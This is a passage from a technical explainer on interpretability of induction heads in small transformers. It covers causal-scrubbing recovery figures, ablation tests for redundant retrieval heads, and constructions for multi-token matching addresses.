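Here m is the number of earlier occurrences of A followed by B, n is the number followed by something else, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose p is 0.01 and β is 2. If A appeared twice earlier and B followed it both times, the probability of B rises from 0.01 to 0.36, and the loss when B comes next falls from 4.6 to 1.0. With one match and one mismatch, the adjustment is zero. A token A was added to the list if the adjustment lowered the average loss by more than a set threshold.

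The test then used every passage whose last token was on the list, whether or not a lookup helped there. Selecting passages by their correct answers would have favoured the circuit more strongly. The list still affects the result, because the team recovered less of the loss when they scored all tokens.

The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on these passages. When the two induction heads received other passages as input, the loss rose to 0.213. All percentages below are shares of this 0.053 increase.

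The other six second-layer heads and every direct route to the logits kept running on the real text. The test therefore covers only where two heads get their inputs, and even a perfect result would leave the rest of the model unexplained. The narrow baseline also makes the test demanding. A model with scrambled induction heads scores 0 on Redwood's scale, but if the baseline were instead a fully ablated model with a loss of, say, 5, the same model would recover 98.9 percent of the distance from 5 to 0.160.

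Each passage took all its substitute values from one fixed partner passage, so differences between hypotheses could not come from a new draw of substitutes. But some of the 0.053 may be spoofing, since a scrambled induction head can copy a token from the partner passage.

### The textbook account recovers 35 percent

The team tested the three parts of the textbook account separately before combining them. When the two heads' values came only from token embeddings, with everything from the first layer replaced, the model recovered 90 percent of the gap. When only the queries were restricted this way, it recovered 51 percent.

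The test of the keys was stricter than keeping the previous-token head. It used the real passage only for the content that this head reads from the preceding position. The head's attention weights and the content from all other positions came from the partner passage. Each address therefore held the right token, but scaled by an attention weight from the partner passage. This version recovered 79 percent.

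The 79 percent recovered in the test of the keys is not directly comparable to the 99 percent in Adam Scherlis's test, described earlier, which gave a previous-token head exact previous-token attention. Scherlis changed only that head's attention and left the rest of the model running. The test of the keys also removed the token embedding and the other seven first-layer heads from the keys, and it used borrowed attention weights instead of the ideal pattern.

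With all three restrictions in place, recovery fell to 35 percent, corresponding to a loss of about 0.194. The team was not very surprised, and some of the researchers who wrote the 2022 paper on induction heads had guessed roughly the same figure. The two heads do attend and copy as expected, but they rely on inputs that the textbook account omits, so the 35 percent does not measure how often the lookup happens.

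### Repairing the explanation

The team then revised the hypothesis several times, using each version's score to guide the next. In the table, the columns for queries, keys and values give the recovery when only that input is restricted. The last column gives the product of those three figures, a calculation the Redwood study did not make.

| Explanation of the two heads' inputs | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Product of the three |
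|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| Average first-layer attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| Last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| Previous-token and same-token heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| Same-token heads treated as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| The same, with two kinds of previous-token attention | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

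**Average first-layer attention.** Many first-layer heads put some of their attention on the current token itself. This adds no information from elsewhere in the text, but it changes the vector that represents the token. Write e for the token's embedding, aₕ for the average weight that head h puts on the current position, and Vₕ for the matrix that the head applies to what it copies. The query is then approximately

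q = W_Q (e + Σₕ aₕ Vₕ e)

Training adjusted the query matrix W_Q to the whole sum, so removing the second term damages the query even though that term depends only on the current token. Suppose a match normally scores 6, of which 2.4 comes from the second term. In a 200-token input, removing that term lowers the attention weight on the match from 0.67 to 0.16.

Under the revised hypothesis, the two induction heads could read from every first-layer head, but the first-layer attention weights still came from the partner passage. This tests whether the induction heads use only the typical effect of first-layer attention and do not depend on how it varies with the text. Recovery rose from 51 to 76 percent for the queries and from 90 to 97 percent for the values. The first layer's contribution to what the heads copy was therefore mostly a fixed change to the representation of the copied token.

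**Last three tokens.** The next version let the queries and keys use the current token and the two before it, and left the values unchanged. The hypothesis is that more than one token helps determine where the heads look. The heads might respond more strongly when two tokens match instead of one, as in the pattern X A B … X A. They might also favour certain tokens B as targets. Both possibilities involve the same positions, so the rise to 76 percent does not distinguish between them or show how several heads might share a longer address. The team also tried other sets of positions and found that three tokens for both queries and keys was the smallest set that captured nearly all of the effect.

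**Previous-token and same-token heads left intact.** Two first-layer heads, and to some extent a third, attend to all earlier copies of the current token. On a passage about American politics, one of them spread its attention over every occurrence of "Democratic". In this model, positional information enters queries and keys but never values, so a first-layer head copies the same thing from each occurrence. Spreading attention over four copies of a word therefore has the same effect as putting all of it on the current one.

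Borrowed attention weights break this equivalence because the partner passage has its repeated words in different places. A head that always attends to copies of the current token might put only 0.3 of its attention on matching tokens when it uses borrowed weights. Earlier versions of the hypothesis failed partly because of this mismatch. When the team ran the three same-token heads and the previous-token head normally for queries and keys, joint recovery rose to 91 percent.

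**Same-token heads treated as reading only the current token.** The 91 percent came at a price, since the hypothesis no longer said what those four heads do. To make a definite claim about the three same-token heads, the team split each head's output into two parts:

a = b + (a − b)

Here a is the head's actual output and b is the output it would have if it attended only to the current token. The real passage supplied b, and the partner passage supplied a − b. If this difference matters, replacing it should lower recovery. Recovery for the queries fell by only one point, from 98 to 97 percent, so for this purpose the three heads behave as if they read only the current token. The keys were again handled as in the three-token version, which lowered their recovery to 91 percent and joint recovery to 86 percent.

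**Two kinds of previous-token attention.** Most of the remaining shortfall was in the keys, because the previous-token head does not always look one place back. In "I've", it can skip the apostrophe and attend to "I". In an appendix, the team used a short list of rules to sort positions into typical and atypical. A position is atypical if it comes just after "a", "an" or part of certain quotation marks, or if its own token is a full stop or "to". Borrowing attention weights only from positions of the same kind raised recovery for the keys to 94 percent and the joint figure to 89 percent. The team regarded the rules as clearly incomplete, since they class both the position after "a" and a full stop as atypical, although the head looks two places back from the first and one place back from the second.

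### Small omissions compound

The joint figure in each row of the table is within about one percentage point of the product of the three separate figures. This would happen if each omission spoiled the lookup on an independent random share of passages, and the lookup worked only where queries, keys and values were all sound. For the textbook account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or 36 percent, and the measured value was 35 percent. Subtracting the three shortfalls from 100 percent would predict 20 percent, and taking the lowest of the three figures would predict 51 percent.

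Most of the evidence for multiplication comes from the textbook row. In the row that leaves the heads intact, adding the shortfalls also gives 92 percent, so that row does not distinguish between the two rules. There is no general reason for shares of a loss to multiply, and six related experiments on one model do not establish a general rule. Still, separate tests can make an explanation look better than it is. If a circuit had ten parts, and each restriction alone kept 95 percent, multiplication would leave about 60 percent for all ten together.

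A joint figure far below the product also suggests redundancy among the removed parts. For two fully redundant address heads, the product predicts 100 percent recovery after removing both, but actual recovery is 0. The Redwood figures show no such gap between queries, keys and values. This is unsurprising, since a head needs all three and a good value cannot compensate for a bad query. The figures don't show whether several heads redundantly supply one of these inputs, because the test did not remove such heads one by one.

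### Recovery and specificity

A hypothesis that keeps all 54 connections to the two induction heads recovers 100 percent by construction and explains nothing. Recovery therefore has to be considered together with specificity, which is how much of the computation the hypothesis allows a researcher to replace. The version with 91 percent recovery placed no restrictions on what four of the eight first-layer heads sent to the queries and keys. Across the two induction heads, that leaves 16 connections that could carry any useful information.

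The version with 86 percent recovery is 5 points below the 91 percent version, a difference of less than 0.003 in loss, but it specifies much more: what the three same-token heads contribute to the queries, and which positions and attention weights matter for the keys. The team preferred this more specific version and described its recovery as a "decent fraction". It is better evidence about what the main heads do, though the 91 percent figure is better evidence that the list includes them.

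No standard says how many points of recovery justify added detail, so the choice is a judgement. The team also revised the hypothesis in response to earlier scores and paired each passage with the same partner at every stage. Testing on new passages and partners would show how much of the improvement depended on those pairs.

Later methods that decompose a model's weights instead of its heads use a stricter test, in which researchers must be able to ablate the unnecessary components in any combination, not just all at once. This test can detect omitted parts that cancel, like the constant outputs of +1 and −1 described earlier. Zeroing both changes nothing, so the circuit passes the keep-only test, but zeroing only one changes the output and shows that both were active. Researchers have used this kind of weight decomposition to identify induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy version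 of the task.

### Keeping paths up to a given length

A researcher can also choose which paths from token to logits to keep according to their length. Elhage and colleagues did this in 2021 to check whether a two-layer model relied on virtual attention heads, their term for chains in which a second-layer head copies what a first-layer head has already copied. A model with eight heads per layer has 64 such chains, so they could matter together even if each has a tiny effect.

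These chains exist only in the expanded equations, and no single activation corresponds to one. Elhage and colleagues isolated them by running the model several times:

1. The first run leaves the model intact and records all attention weights.
2. The second run imposes those weights but adds no head's output to the residual stream. Its loss is that of the direct path, from embedding to logits. The researchers save what each head would have written.
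3. The third run adds the saved outputs, which the heads computed from embeddings alone. Its loss includes single heads but no chains. The researchers save the new outputs, which do include chains.
4. The fourth run adds these new outputs. In a two-layer model, this restores every path.

The drop in loss from one run to the next gives the marginal effect of each path length. If the losses in runs two to four were 7.0, 3.2 and 3.1, single heads would lower the loss by 3.8 and chains by 0.1. Chains also had a small marginal effect in the actual model. When the researchers divided the single-head paths by layer, the second-layer heads mattered more. They concluded that anyone studying such a model should begin with the direct path and the individual heads, especially those in the second layer.

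This result also survives the correction described earlier, because the bug affected only the diagram of connections between heads and not the ablation.

Fixing the attention weights hides the contribution of address heads, as it does in a pattern-preserving ablation. Elhage and colleagues state that the result concerns only copied content and suggest that variants of the procedure could isolate the paths through queries or keys.

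In its test of the values, Redwood examined nearly the same question and found a 10 percent shortfall when the first layer's contribution was missing. The two findings are compatible, because 10 percent of 0.053 is about 0.005 in loss, which would be very hard to notice beside the total effect of all the heads in a model. Whether such an effect is negligible depends on whether the aim is to explain the whole model or two particular heads.

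### Testing circuits traced one connection at a time

Redwood began with a hypothesis and corrected it. Another approach is to measure every connection first, build a circuit from the strongest ones, and then run that circuit alone. Gibson, Cui and Reddy did this for two-layer models with MLPs in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (April 2026, revised November 2026).

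Gibson and colleagues trained models on sequences in which each item was one of ten states. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a random process in which the current state alone sets the probabilities of the next one. The training set contained a fixed number of chains. A model trained on 1,024 chains learned to retrieve, finding earlier occurrences of the current state and averaging what had followed them, as an induction head does. Models trained on few chains eventually learned to recognise which chain had produced the sequence and to recall its probabilities from their weights. The researchers traced one circuit for each of these strategies, and two more for simpler strategies that use only how often each state occurs.

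The model has one attention head per layer and 23 connections, with queries, keys and values treated separately. The researchers replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its mean over 512 sequences, and measured the KL divergence of the predictions from those of the intact model. Connections whose normalised effect exceeded 0.25 formed a first version of the circuit. The researchers then ablated all the remaining connections together, and tested whether adding or removing connections improved the result.

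Three of the four circuits changed at this second stage. In the retrieval circuit, a connection between the two MLPs was unnecessary. The direct connection from the retrieval head to the logits had fallen below the threshold, but restoring it improved the circuit significantly. The likely reason is that the head's output also reaches the logits through the second MLP. In the intact model, this route can partly compensate when the direct connection is ablated, so ablating one connection at a time underestimates the direct connection's importance.

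The repaired retrieval circuit also differs from the textbook one. The retrieval head takes its query, key and value mainly from the first layer's MLP, which processes the current and previous states together, rather than directly from the token and the first attention layer. Gibson and colleagues consider the two arrangements functionally equivalent. Redwood's weakest result also suggests that the retrieval head works with tokens the first layer has already transformed, since queries built from raw token embeddings recovered only 51 percent.

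Gibson and colleagues report that their models retain much of their performance when restricted to the traced circuits. They scored each restricted model by its divergence from the intact model, divided by the divergence expected from a uniform guess. On this scale, 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no better than guessing. They plotted the results and called the remaining divergence "reasonably low", but did not give a recovery percentage. Comparing such a percentage with Redwood's 86 percent would be misleading anyway, because a uniform guess is a far easier baseline to beat than a working model with two scrambled heads.

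Removing any connection from the final circuits increased the divergence, and adding one reduced it only slightly. This is good evidence that no small change would improve the circuits. But 23 connections allow more than eight million possible circuits, and a very different one might perform as well.

The method worked less well for some of the models that memorised their chains. The circuit for recognising a chain came from a model trained on 32 chains. In models trained on 64 and 128 chains, the corresponding circuit performed poorly by itself and needed many more connections to recover performance. A different experiment still supported the basic explanation of these models, which is that the second attention layer averages information about pairs of neighbouring states into one vector that appears to identify the chain. When the researchers moved this vector from a sequence produced by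 one chain into a sequence produced by another, the model's predictions switched to the first chain's probabilities. The rest of the model kept running during this experiment, so it could confirm what the vector does but not that the listed connections were enough to produce and use it.

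## Finding redundant retrieval heads in the second layer

A researcher can miss every redundant retrieval head by removing heads one at a time, just as Gibson and colleagues underestimated a connection by ablating connections separately. Finding these heads also requires keeping one head at a time and removing the others.

### Removing one head and keeping one head

Both tests leave the first layer intact, so every address is in place and only retrieval can fail. In the remove-one test, the researcher ablates a single second-layer head and measures how much performance drops. In the keep-one test, the researcher ablates all the second-layer heads except one and measures how well the model still performs. With eight heads, the two tests take 16 runs, plus one run of the intact model and one with all eight heads ablated, compared with 256 runs to test every subset.

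The keep-one test comes from research on shrinking models. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) reduced one layer at a time to its best head, in a translation model with 16 heads per layer and in the language model BERT with 12. They chose the best head on one set of examples and tested it on another. One head was enough in most layers. But keeping only one head in the last layer that connects the translation to the source sentence lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality from 0 to 100, by at least 13.5 points.

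The hypothetical four-head model from the discussion of scores shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. Its heads add 4, 2, 1 and 1 to the margin of a two-way choice. The percentages below are shares of the loss that the four heads remove together.

| Head | Added to margin | Loss benefit destroyed by removing it | Loss benefit recovered by keeping only it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.6% | 97.4% |
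| 2 | 2 | 0.3% | 81.7% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1% | 54.8% |
| Sum | 8 | about 3% | about 289% |

The four heads together account for 3 percent of the benefit in the remove-one test and 289 percent in the keep-one test. Accuracy is even less informative, since it stays at 100 percent in all eight runs. Only the margin can be used to divide the credit sensibly, because removing a head lowers it by exactly the amount that the head adds on its own, so the two tests give the same result.

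The two tests agree on the margin in any two-layer attention-only model that does not rescale vectors before the logits, because the second-layer heads' outputs add together. They disagree only on accuracy and loss, which are not proportional to the margin. In models with MLPs or more layers, they can disagree on the margin too.

If removing a head does little harm but the head performs well alone, other heads can do the same job. When a head depends on others to produce the right answer, removing it does a lot of harm and it performs badly alone. For example, suppose the rest of the model contributes −3 to the right answer's margin over the wrong one, and two retrieval heads each add 2. Together the heads bring the margin to 1, but with only one of them it is −1 and the model gives the wrong answer. A head that has little effect in both tests may be irrelevant, or its contribution may be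 too small to show up in the score.

### Eight retrieval heads on a labelling task

Singh and colleagues ran both tests on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer and 64-dimensional vectors. Each input contained two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a query character that matched one of them. The model had to output the matching character's label. A separate image network, fixed during training, converted each character into a vector.

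The main data set had 50 characters, with one image of each, and five labels. Labels changed from one input to the next, so the model could not learn a fixed label for a character. The 50 characters form 1,225 pairs, and the five labels form 10 pairs, of which 8 appeared in training. Each combination of a character pair and a label pair has eight arrangements, depending on the order of the characters, which label each one gets, and which one is the query. This gives 1,225 × 8 × 8, or 78,400 training sequences. Only the final answer counted toward the training loss.

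For a while, the model chose randomly between the two labels in the input, which gave 50 percent accuracy. Choosing randomly among all five labels would have given 20 percent. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99 percent. The model also did well on 100 unseen characters and on the label pairs held out of training, so it had learned a general lookup. As noted earlier, the first layer's direct route to the output contributed almost nothing to this accuracy, so the second-layer heads produced the answers.

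The researchers measured how strongly each head retrieved by subtracting its attention to the wrong label from its attention to the correct one. All eight second-layer heads attended more to the correct label. Head 3 had the largest difference and was the first to develop one.

| Active second-layer heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except one of the seven weaker heads | almost unchanged |
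| All except Head 3 | about 98% |
| Only Head 3 | 98% |
| Only Head 2 | 75% |
| Only Head 5 | 65% |

The remove-one test alone would have shown one head with a small effect and seven with almost none. The keep-one test shows that Head 3 can do nearly the whole task alone. The other seven together can also do nearly the whole task, although the weaker ones perform much worse alone. A head that copied both labels equally would score 50 percent. From that baseline, Head 2 covers about half the distance to 99.99 percent, and Head 5 about 29 percent.

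Singh and colleagues describe the heads as additive. When they activated the heads one at a time, from strongest to weakest, the loss fell at every step, with or without Head 3. Models of this kind are largely additive by design, so the more informative finding is that the heads all push towards the correct label.

The pattern held across five models with different starting weights. Among their 40 second-layer heads, those whose attention favored the correct label more strongly generally did better alone. Attention is therefore a useful guide to which heads to test in this task, but the evidence that a head's output helps comes from the ablations.

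### Why spare heads form

The task does not require several retrieval heads. Singh and colleagues trained eight more models from the same starting weights, each with a different second-layer head active and the other seven switched off throughout. Every model reached near-perfect accuracy on the training data, but more slowly than the full model, so the extra heads seem to speed up learning.

Head 2 solves the task when trained alone, but when it is trained with seven other heads and then tested by itself, it reaches only 75 percent. Training one head from scratch can therefore show that one head is enough for the task, but finding out what each head does in the full model requires ablating heads in that model.

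One possible explanation is that the heads compete during training and the fastest learners form first. Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and formed first in the full model. But the rest of the order does not match. Head 1 formed second in the full model, though it was the third slowest when trained alone. It may have developed sooner because Head 3 was already there. With Head 3 and just one other head, the model learned almost as fast as the full one.

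The slower heads might stay weak because the loss gradient shrinks as the margin grows. In a two-way choice with margin m, the loss falls with added margin at a rate of 1/(1 + e^m), which is the probability of the wrong answer. This rate is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Once one head has brought the margin to 4, a small further increase therefore lowers the loss about 28 times less than it would have at 0. Training then does little to strengthen or remove slower heads that have already begun to retrieve.

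Singh and colleagues considered a more specific idea, that later heads form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. On its own, Head 3 got 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong. The other heads tended to do worse on those sequences than on average, when they should have done better if they had specialised in them. Head 5, for example, scored 56 percent on them, compared with 65 percent overall. These sequences seem to be hard for the other heads too.

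Another test gave the idea some support. Singh and colleagues forced each head to attend only to the correct label, so that the remaining mistakes came from copying. Head 3's errors fell from 1,553 to 58, so nearly all of its mistakes had come from attending to the wrong place. Its copying errors were relatively common for two of the five labels, on which Heads 1 and 5 made almost none. However, only Head 1 did better than its own average on the 58 remaining sequences, and they left the question open.

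### Shared retrieval in other two-layer models

Other two-layer models also spread retrieval over several heads, though not always. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained models on character sequences containing a few trigger characters. Each trigger's successor was fixed within a sequence but changed between sequences, so the model had to look it up. A model with one head per layer predicted the successors with more than 99 percent accuracy when the triggers were always the same characters, and with 95 percent when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55 percent.

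With four heads per layer, one first-layer head did most of the attending to previous tokens, while several second-layer heads shared the retrieval. As in the labelling task, the model used more heads than the task required. The evidence for this sharing comes from attention maps, which show where heads attend but not how much their outputs matter. The second-layer heads could be substitutes for one another, or each could contribute a necessary part. Bietti and colleagues point out that identifying the roles of redundant heads requires interventions.

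Two retrieval heads can also overlap without being duplicates. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) follows two induction heads through the training of a two-layer attention-only language model. The refined local learning coefficient estimates how much information it takes to specify a head's weights well enough to keep the loss low. Computing it involves making small random changes to the head's weights and measuring how much the loss rises on a chosen kind of text.

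The two heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly identical values on the general training text by the end of training, but 1:6 had a clearly higher value on computer code. Ablations supported this difference. The predictions most harmed by removing 1:6 more often involved punctuation and special characters, while those most harmed by removing 1:7 had less to do with syntax. A single average over mixed text could therefore make the two heads look interchangeable.

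Head 1:7 also formed several thousand training steps before 1:6. To check this, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues ablated each head in turn at many points in training and compared the loss late in a text with the loss early in it. A model that makes good use of earlier text has a lower loss at the 500th token than at the 50th. This advantage appeared when 1:6 formed if 1:7 was ablated, and when 1:7 formed if 1:6 was ablated.

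When a model has only two retrieval heads, removing one is the same as keeping only the other, so the experiment performs both tests at once. It shows that each head can support some use of earlier text without the other, but not that either could replace the other on every kind of text.

Not every two-layer model has redundant retrieval heads. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis reported that Redwood's two-layer attention-only models often had just one previous-token head and one induction head. Researchers therefore have to test each model to find out how many retrieval heads it has, rather than infer the number from the architecture.

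### Removing the strongest heads from larger models

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* applied the remove-one idea to groups of heads in six larger models. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by a copy of that block. The benefit from repetition was defined as the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the copy. In GPT-2 small, the losses were 12.61 and 0.21 nats, so the benefit was 12.40 nats.

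The study then ranked heads by how much they attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and replaced the outputs of the top five with averages. In GPT-2 small, the loss on the copy rose to 7.65, while the loss on the first block hardly changed. The remaining benefit was 4.86 nats, 60.8 percent less than before the removal. Removing random sets of five heads from the same layers typically reduced the benefit by 0.5 percent. In all six models, other heads preserved part of the benefit after the top five were removed.

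The study also removed larger groups of heads. It built these groups from the weights alone, linking two heads when the later one was unusually well placed to read the earlier one's output. In GPT-2 small, one group contained 30 heads, including all five top induction heads. In some other models, one or two of the top five fell outside the group, so the third column of the table counts only those inside it. Every figure is the percentage of the benefit that removal destroyed.

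| Model | Top five heads | Those of the five in the group | Rest of the group | Sum of the two parts | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 133.7 | 94.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6 | 1.0 | 102.0 | 103.0 | 108.5 |
| GPT-Neo | 63.7 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 164.2 | 101.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0 | 18.5 | 92.1 | 110.6 | 86.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3 | 35.7 | 96.9 | 132.6 | 97.1 |

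Values above 100 percent mean that the damaged model predicted the copy worse than it predicted the first block. GPT-2 small and medium give the clearest evidence, because removing random groups of the same size destroyed less than 3 percent of their benefit. The rows for GPT-2 large and GPT-Neo are less reliable, because random removals destroyed more than 20 percent of the benefit in GPT-2 large and most of it in GPT-Neo.

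### When the parts sum to more than the whole

In four of the six models, the damage from removing each of the group's two parts separately added up to more than the damage from removing the whole group at once. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* describes the parts as overlapping heavily. Their effects overlap, but the parts may still do different jobs.

Let D(A) be the damage from removing a set of heads A, and D(A ∪ B) the damage from removing A and B together. The overlap is

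overlap = D(A) + D(B) − D(A ∪ B)

If A is the only address head and B is the only retrieval head, removing either or both destroys 100 percent of the benefit. The overlap, which is the sum of the separate losses minus the joint loss, is then 100 points. If A and B are instead perfect substitutes, removing either one destroys nothing and removing both destroys everything, so the overlap is −100 points. A positive overlap therefore suggests that the heads depend on each other, and a negative overlap suggests that they can replace each other.

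Measuring damage by the loss weakens the second conclusion but not the first. If heads only add to the margin of a two-way choice, each further drop of the same size in the margin raises the loss by more than the one before. Removing two helpful heads together therefore always raises the loss by at least the sum of their separate effects. In the four-head model, removing head 1 alone eliminates 2.6 percent of the benefit and removing head 2 alone eliminates 0.3 percent, but removing both eliminates 18.3 percent. Heads that only add to the same margin can thus produce a sum below the whole but not above it, so a sum below the whole may reflect the shape of the loss rather than true substitutes.

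In GPT-2 small, the overlap between the five induction heads and the rest of the group is 39 points, probably because the other 25 heads include a previous-token head and others that supply the induction heads with information. By the same figures, removing the five from the group leaves 39 percent of the benefit, and keeping only the five leaves 27 percent, so both parts matter. In the labelling model, by contrast, accuracy was about 98 percent both without Head 3 and with only Head 3, so either part could do almost the whole task.

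Dividing the 25 other heads further gives the opposite result. Removing the previous-token head alone destroyed 1.9 percent of the benefit, and removing the remaining 24 destroyed 13.5 percent. Removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9 percent, far more than the two effects' sum of 15.4 percent. This is much better evidence of redundancy than the sum of 133.7 percent. The 13.5 percent is uncertain because one of its five random comparison sets destroyed 36.1 percent. However, no random set matched to the full 25 destroyed more than 3.5 percent.

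The same 30 heads can give a sum above or below the value for the whole group, depending on how a researcher divides them. Two parts sum to 133.7 percent and three parts sum to 76.2 percent, compared with 94.7 percent for the whole group. A sum close to the whole group's value does not prove that the parts are independent, because dependence between some heads can cancel redundancy between others.

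The figures for GPT-2 medium do not settle whether its induction heads are redundant. Removing the top five destroyed only 4.7 percent of the benefit, either because other heads do the same retrieval or because these five never contributed much. Keeping the five and removing the rest of the group destroyed 75.4 percent, but that removal may also have taken away the addresses the five need. A fair keep-one test would leave the address heads in place and remove only the other retrieval heads. In a two-layer model, the address heads and retrieval heads are already in separate layers. In a deeper model, a researcher has to identify the address heads first, and later heads may also change their behaviour after the removal.

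## Finding an address spread over several first-layer heads

Several first-layer heads may write an address together. The address is divided if each head writes a different part, such as the previous token or the token before it, and duplicated if several heads write the same part. A proposed circuit that omits one head of a divided address can no longer distinguish some positions, while one that omits a duplicate still makes the same distinctions, but less sharply. Removing a single head may do little damage in either case, so removals alone seldom show whether an address is divided or duplicated.

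### Matching on the last two tokens

The textbook lookup matches on one token, which works poorly when that token is common. After "of the", finding every earlier "of the" helps much more than finding every earlier "the". The two induction heads that Redwood studied in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* used the last three tokens. A two-layer model can build a multi-token address in more than one way, and the known constructions need different numbers of heads.

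D'Angelo and colleagues proved that k first-layer heads and one second-layer head can match on the last k tokens. The first head copies the token one place back, the second copies the token two places back, and so on. Each writes to its own part of the vector. Let x(j) be the token at position j and T the last position. For k = 2, the second-layer head computes

score(T, j) = β₁ · [x(j−1) = x(T)] + β₂ · [x(j−2) = x(T−1)]

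Each bracket is 1 if its two tokens are equal and 0 otherwise, and β₁ and β₂ set how much each match counts. Suppose β₁ is 6, β₂ is 4, and the input is X A B Y A C X D E X A. The last two tokens are X A, so the head should copy B. The construction excludes the first two positions, which have fewer than two predecessors.

| Token at the position | Two tokens before it | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
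| B | X A | 6 + 4 = 10 | 0.979 |
| C | Y A | 6 | 0.018 |
| E | X D | 4 | 0.002 |
| each of the other six | no match | 0 | below 0.001 |

If the input had no full match, most of the attention would go to C, so the head falls back on partial matches without a separate rule. As β₁ and β₂ grow, the head comes closer to counting only full matches.

In this construction, the previous-token head writes x(j−1) into the address and, at the last position, fetches x(T−1) for the query. Removing it everywhere erases both terms and lowers the score of B from 10 to 0, whereas removing the other head lowers it to 6. To measure what the previous-token head contributes to the address alone, a researcher has to remove its output only from the second layer's keys, which lowers the score of B to 4.

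Trained models can learn the same design. D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer models on sequences of five states in which the next state depended on the last two. One first-layer head copied from one position back and another from two positions back, even in a standard transformer with MLPs and layer normalisation. In one version of the task, contexts that shared their most recent state tended to have similar continuations, and the models learned a larger β₁ than β₂. This ordering fits the task, but D'Angelo and colleagues did not prove that it is optimal.

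*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) gives a construction in which the number of heads does not grow with k. One first-layer head packs the whole address into a weighted sum, and a second head packs the query in the same way. For k = 2,

address(j) = ¼ x(j−1) + ¾ x(j−2)

query(T) = ¼ x(T) + ¾ x(T−1)

Here each token stands for a vector with a 1 in its own slot and 0 elsewhere. The unequal weights preserve the order of the tokens, since equal weights would give X A and A X the same address. The second-layer head compares query and address by cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by their lengths. For the query X A:

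| Two tokens before the position | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| X A | 0.625 | 1 |
| X X | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| X D | 0.563 | 0.9 |
| A X | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| Y A | 0.063 | 0.1 |

The raw dot product would be highest at the wrong position, the one after X X, because an address made of one repeated token is a longer vector. The construction corrects this by using layer normalisation to divide by length. The head must then multiply the similarity by a large factor, because the scores for X D (0.9) and X X (0.95) are close to the full match's score of 1. A factor of 60 gives the full match a lead of only 6 over X D and 3 over X X.

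*What One Cannot, Two Can* also proves that a single first-layer head is enough. An MLP between the attention layers rebuilds the query from the packed address at the last position. It identifies the older token, x(T−2), and subtracts its share, which leaves ¼ x(T−1). Tripling this and adding ¼ x(T) gives the required query. In an experiment with one head per layer and sequences that depended on the last three states, the first-layer head attended almost only to the three preceding positions, with weights that rose with distance, as the construction predicts.

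The same two-token lookup can therefore use one first-layer head or two. Two heads may each write half the address, or one may write all of it while the other builds the query. The packed versions need MLPs and normalisation, so they do not carry over to attention-only models. Still, we cannot infer how many address heads a model has from the number of tokens it matches on.

### A divided address under removal

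In the first construction, with strengths of 6 and 4, a researcher removes each address head from the keys only. One position in the input matches fully, and all the others score 0.

| Address heads left | Score of the match | Attention on it, 50 positions | Attention on it, 200 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 10 | 0.998 | 0.991 |
| first only | 6 | 0.892 | 0.670 |
| second only | 4 | 0.527 | 0.215 |
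| neither | 0 | 0.020 | 0.005 |

With 50 positions, removing the first head lowers attention by 0.471 and removing the second lowers it by 0.106. Removing both lowers it by 0.978, more than the sum of 0.577, as if the heads could replace each other. With 200 positions, removing both lowers attention by 0.986, less than the 1.097 sum of the separate losses, as if the heads depended on each other. Neither conclusion describes the heads, because the heads and their scores are the same in both inputs.

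The softmax causes the reversal, and taking log-odds undoes it. When n other positions all score 0, a match with score s and attention weight w satisfies

ln(w / (1 − w)) = s − ln n

With 50 positions, n is 49 and the log-odds are 6.1 with both heads, 2.1 with only the first, 0.1 with only the second and −3.9 with neither. Removing the second head therefore lowers the log-odds by 4, removing the first lowers them by 6, and removing both lowers them by 10, the sum of the separate losses. The losses add up this way for any input length. When the other positions have unequal scores, a researcher can compare the match with one other position at a time, because the logarithm of the ratio of two positions' attention weights equals the difference between their scores.

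The effect of removing a head is even harder to see in the loss than in the attention. Suppose the retrieval head adds 4 times its attention weight to the logit of each token it attends to, and the model chooses between the matching token and one other. For 50 positions, the next table gives the damage from each removal as a share of the damage from removing both heads.

| Measure | Remove second head | Remove first head | Sum |
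|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the match | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Attention, or margin | 11% | 48% | 59% |
| Loss | 1% | 15% | 16% |

The second head writes one of the two tokens in the address, but it looks dispensable if we measure only the loss. The softmax over positions hides part of its contribution, and the softmax over answers hides most of the rest.

### Telling division from duplication

The figures in the last two tables don't depend on what the two heads write. They would be the same if both heads wrote the previous token, with strengths of 6 and 4. So a researcher who removes heads and tests the model on prompts with one clear match cannot tell a divided address from a duplicated one, even by measuring scores directly.

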